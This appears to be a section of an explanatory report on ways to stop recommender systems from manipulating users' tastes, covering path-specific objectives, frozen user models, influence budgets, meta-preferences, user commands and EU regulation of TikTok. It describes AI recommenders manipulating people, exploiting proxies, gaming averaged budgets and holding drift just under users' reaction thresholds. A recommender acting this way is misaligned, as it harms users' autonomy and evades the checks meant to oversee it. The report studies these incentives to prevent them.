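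### Removing the credit for changed tastes

A designer can instead keep the long horizon but stop rewarding the system for later clicks it gains by changing the user's beliefs or tastes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the state into a robust part and a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example of the delicate part. The system may respond to them but shouldn't use them as a means to an end.

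The method has four steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as a random recommendation.
2. Predict how the user's tastes would develop after the default action.
3. For each candidate action, calculate the long-run reward as if tastes developed in that default way, while letting everything else follow from the candidate.
4. Take the action with the highest result.

As a formula, the score is

score(a) = E[return | action a, tastes as they would be after the default action]

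If the default leaves Ana's initial taste alone, the boxing plan scores 20 and the gardening plan 60.

In a toy problem from the paper, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes and collects 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person stayed put. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path. Similarly, a recommender could show boxing to Ana if a friend had already got her interested, but it would earn nothing extra for creating the interest.

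Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, in 100 runs. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since a site may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. The procedure that copies successful recommenders scored each one as if interests had stayed at their initial values or followed a default path. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, while loyalty changed as much and accuracy was comparable. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

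That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers knew how recommendations changed interests. A platform would have to estimate this, and experiments alone aren't enough beyond a single step. Suppose Ana clicks on gossip tonight. The click changes tomorrow's slate, which is allowed to count, and strengthens her interest in gossip, which isn't. To separate the two effects over several days, the platform would need to know what would happen if the slate changed as though she had clicked, but her interest changed as though she hadn't. No A/B test can create that situation, so the calculation has to rely on further assumptions.

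The method also protects people only if the system does little harm when it isn't trying to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. It fails if, for example, the content that best suits someone's present worldview also radicalises them, because an accurate recommender would show that content even if it weren't rewarded for radicalising them. Stability also failed in their simulation, where even random recommendations changed readers' interests.

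### Rewards from a frozen model of the user

Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler version. The platform fits a model of the user's original opinions, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. The recommender then gains no reward by changing the user.

Most platforms already have click models, so the idea is relatively easy to implement, but the frozen model goes out of date. If Ana takes up boxing at a local gym, it will go on rewarding gardening videos. Refitting the model every month would solve that problem, but the new model would also reflect any change in taste that the recommender had caused. A recommender whose horizon reaches past the next refit could gain reward from such a change.

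A less obvious weakness is that a frozen model may already contain the influence. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that platforms usually train click models on past behaviour, some of which was influenced by earlier recommendations. Suppose many people in the logs watched three boxing videos and then clicked on boxing more often. A model fitted to these logs predicts more clicks after three boxing videos, so a recommender rewarded according to those predictions still gains by showing the videos.

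The paper suggests testing for this by asking whether the trained policy would be different if people reacted differently to recommendations. If it would, the policy has adapted to the way people are influenced. A frozen model trained on ordinary logs fails the test, even though the usual causal diagram shows no incentive to change opinions. The diagram is the same whether or not the model's predictions include influence, so *Discovering Agents* questions how far anyone can rely on such diagrams alone.

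*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* had already warned that the predictions must leave out the effect of changed opinions. It also warned about proxies. For example, a platform might stop rewarding its recommender for changing political opinions but still reward it for new follows. In the experiment on X, the algorithm seems to have shifted opinions partly by leading people to follow conservative accounts. A system that learned to increase follows could therefore have the same effect on opinions as one rewarded for changing them.

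### A budget for influence

The methods above remove a motive but put no limit on how far tastes can move. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the movement itself. Let Δ_t be the distance at time t between users' expected tastes under the recommender and their expected tastes under a baseline policy. The recommender may maximise its estimate of the user's well-being as long as

Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B  and  Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t

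where B is the total influence budget. Penalties for taste shifts or polarisation let a system accept more influence in exchange for enough engagement, but a fixed budget does not.

Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, a lasting shift uses more of it than a brief one of the same size. A shift of 0.4 that lasts 5 weeks uses 2 units, as does a shift of 0.1 that lasts 20 weeks. With a budget of 2 over 100 weeks, a permanent shift could be no larger than 0.02.

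Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how quickly tastes may shift, but the second condition limits only the size of the gap from the baseline, so a recommender could open the whole permitted gap in one step. To limit speed, the condition would have to cap the change in the gap between consecutive steps. The formulas also use averages, so opposite shifts can cancel out if a platform applies the budget to its whole audience. If a recommender made half its users 0.3 keener on a political party and the other half 0.3 less keen, the average wouldn't change and the measured influence would be zero.

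The measurement needed to enforce the budget would also be expensive. A platform has to know what tastes would be under the baseline, and the most direct way to find out is to keep a group of users on it. Small average shifts show up only in very large groups, so a platform could check a small budget for its audience as a whole but could hardly check it for one person.

The main objection concerns the baseline, because different choices would permit very different amounts of influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's tastes are already harmful, as in addiction, because the rule would protect the addiction too.

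The budget is one of several conditions in their proposal. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that people looking back from their final tastes would not have preferred any readily available alternative. Ten evenings of boxing would pass this test, because a viewer who had come to like boxing would approve of them. The budget would therefore have to catch changes in taste that people endorse afterwards. Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch, without experiments, and leave open the distance measure, the baseline and the size of the budget.

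### Asking users what they want to want

None of these methods can tell a welcome change in taste from an unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal analysis can't do so, and that the recommender has to learn users' meta-preferences, meaning what they think of their own tastes. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't.

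People can also have wishes about their future tastes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to enjoy them, for fear of missing out on good food. A recommender that protected this person's initial taste would preserve a dislike the person wants to lose. People also care how their tastes change. Many would be glad to become jazz lovers by exploring the music themselves but would object if a platform made them jazz lovers without asking.

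Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent before showing them an item likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it.

Users' consent is a clearer test of proactive recommenders than their final tastes. If an influence path leads Eric from science fiction to *The Notebook*, he will approve of the result because his taste has changed, although he never agreed to that target. To get meaningful consent, the platform would have to name the target at the start. Telling people may still not be enough, since Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and understand how it works.

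Such a request depends on forecasting how each item will change the user, which nobody has shown recommenders can do reliably for an individual. Frequent questions would also interrupt the feed. Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the deeper objection that a recommender could first change the user's meta-preferences and then change the user's tastes with permission. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary tastes but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

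### Direct control of the feed

Users can also give instructions about the feed without discussing their tastes. In *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) built RecBot, which accepts written commands in an ordinary shopping feed. One language model sorts each command into what the user wants and what they want to avoid, and separates strict rules, such as a price below $50, from looser preferences, such as romantic films. A second model then uses tools to filter and rescore the items based on both the commands and the user's past behaviour.

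In a three-month A/B test on the homepage of a large shopping platform, the frequency of negative feedback fell by 0.71% and the variety of clicked categories rose by 1.44%. The value of goods sold rose by 1.40%, so giving users more control didn't reduce sales. About 57% of users' commands were negative, and dislikes are hard to infer from clicks alone.

Unlike the other remedies, a strict rule works without any estimate of taste. If Ana bans gossip and the platform obeys, no policy, whatever its discount factor, can steer Ana toward gossip by showing it. But the ban lasts only as long as Ana wants it to, and it doesn't cover tastes Ana hasn't thought to exclude. RecBot's test measured purchases and feedback, not whether people's tastes moved in directions they would have chosen.

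People who can't give a recommender commands have to influence their feed through what they click. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, using agents driven by a language model. The agents tried to make recommenders show as many items as possible from a chosen category. Even after 200 rounds, the best method had uncovered only about 55% of the target items. After 20 rounds on a film dataset, the agents had found 19.6% of war films but only 6.8% of films noirs. They found just 6.4% of romance films, although the dataset contains 471 of them and only 44 films noirs, probably because romance overlaps with so many other genres that clicking on a romance film doesn't clearly indicate a preference for romance. The study used research models and simulated users, so the percentages may not apply to commercial feeds.

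Existing controls on commercial feeds can be weak. In the European Commission's view, tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while, and refreshing the feed helps only briefly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

### Users who click less

When controls fail, people can still use the service less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, extend the earlier model of reactive users to people who also influence one another. Opinions run from −1 to 1. A user who clicks on a recommendation u moves to

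x ← α · (innate opinion) + β · (neighbours' average) + (1 − α − β) · u

and a user who doesn't click moves to a weighted average of the first two alone, with weights α/(α + β) and β/(α + β). A reactive user starts with some probability of clicking and divides it by a fixed number whenever their opinion has drifted too far from the innate one.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this probability falls to zero if the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions are both far enough from the user's innate opinion. The recommender then affects the user only through their neighbours. For example, if everyone has an innate opinion of 0, the recommender always shows content at 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, people who always click settle at an opinion of about 0.29. A single user who stops clicking still drifts to 0.11, entirely because of other people's influence.

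Cutting back is worthwhile only for users who care a lot about drift. In the model, a user's utility is λ times the average enjoyment per step, minus (1 − λ) times the final drift. If each item in the example is worth 0.5, stopping beats always clicking in the long run when λ is below about 0.26, so the user must weight drift nearly three times as much as enjoyment.

The platform in the model earns a point per click, so it earns less when users react. This might deter a long-horizon recommender from moving people too far, but the theoretical results assume that the platform always shows the same content, so they don't test whether it would learn to hold back. If it did learn this, it might keep each user's drift just below the level that triggers a reaction. The remedy also depends on people remembering what they used to think.

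### What the law required at the end of 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the most relevant duties. Article 27 requires platforms, apart from small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. A platform could comply by stating that its feed favours videos a user is likely to watch to the end. The article does not specifically require it to disclose a discount factor or to say whether training rewards changes in users' tastes.

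Article 38 also requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed is one way to comply. Without a profile, the platform can't choose a path for each user, but a recommender that shows everyone the same items could still steer its audience as a whole. The option may also come too late for some people. In the experiment on X, switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't clearly reverse the algorithmic feed's effect on users' opinions.

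Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess systemic risks from the design of their services, including harm to mental health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The listed measures include testing and adapting recommender systems. A regulator could therefore object to a training objective that creates such a risk, although neither article prescribes a particular objective.

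Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits subliminal techniques, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. A recommender that slowly made people fonder of cheap music would probably fall outside the ban, because the harm would be hard to prove. One that led vulnerable users towards self-harm might fall within it if the other conditions were met. The ban would then apply because of the technique and its consequences, regardless of the reward the recommender was trained on.

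Enforcement has come mainly through the Digital Services Act. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive. It said TikTok needed to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting its recommender. In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors.

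A third set of preliminary findings, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risk (Article 34) or taken effective measures against it (Article 35). Isola adds that the findings matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

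TikTok can contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. Martin reports that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social network's engagement-based recommender. They deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, because the suspected harm came from repetition. They analysed around 20,000 videos along with internal documents, and one official said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm.

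This case comes closest to regulating the training objective. The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, rather than on signals such as viewing time. If the demand became binding, TikTok would have to change what its recommender responds to and perhaps what it learns to maximise. The demand wouldn't necessarily shorten the recommender's horizon, so a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction over a year could still gain by changing what they say they want.

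The EU may adopt a more specific rule for children. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to protect minors, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list adapting recommender systems among the possible measures (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, introduced in September 2026, aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

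The proposal's effect would depend largely on the word "solely", since a recommender that gave 95% of its weight to viewing time and 5% to a survey answer might comply. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, according to Smalley (2026), *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. The Digital Fairness Act, which Galissaire expects to address many of the same design practices, was also still to come in September.
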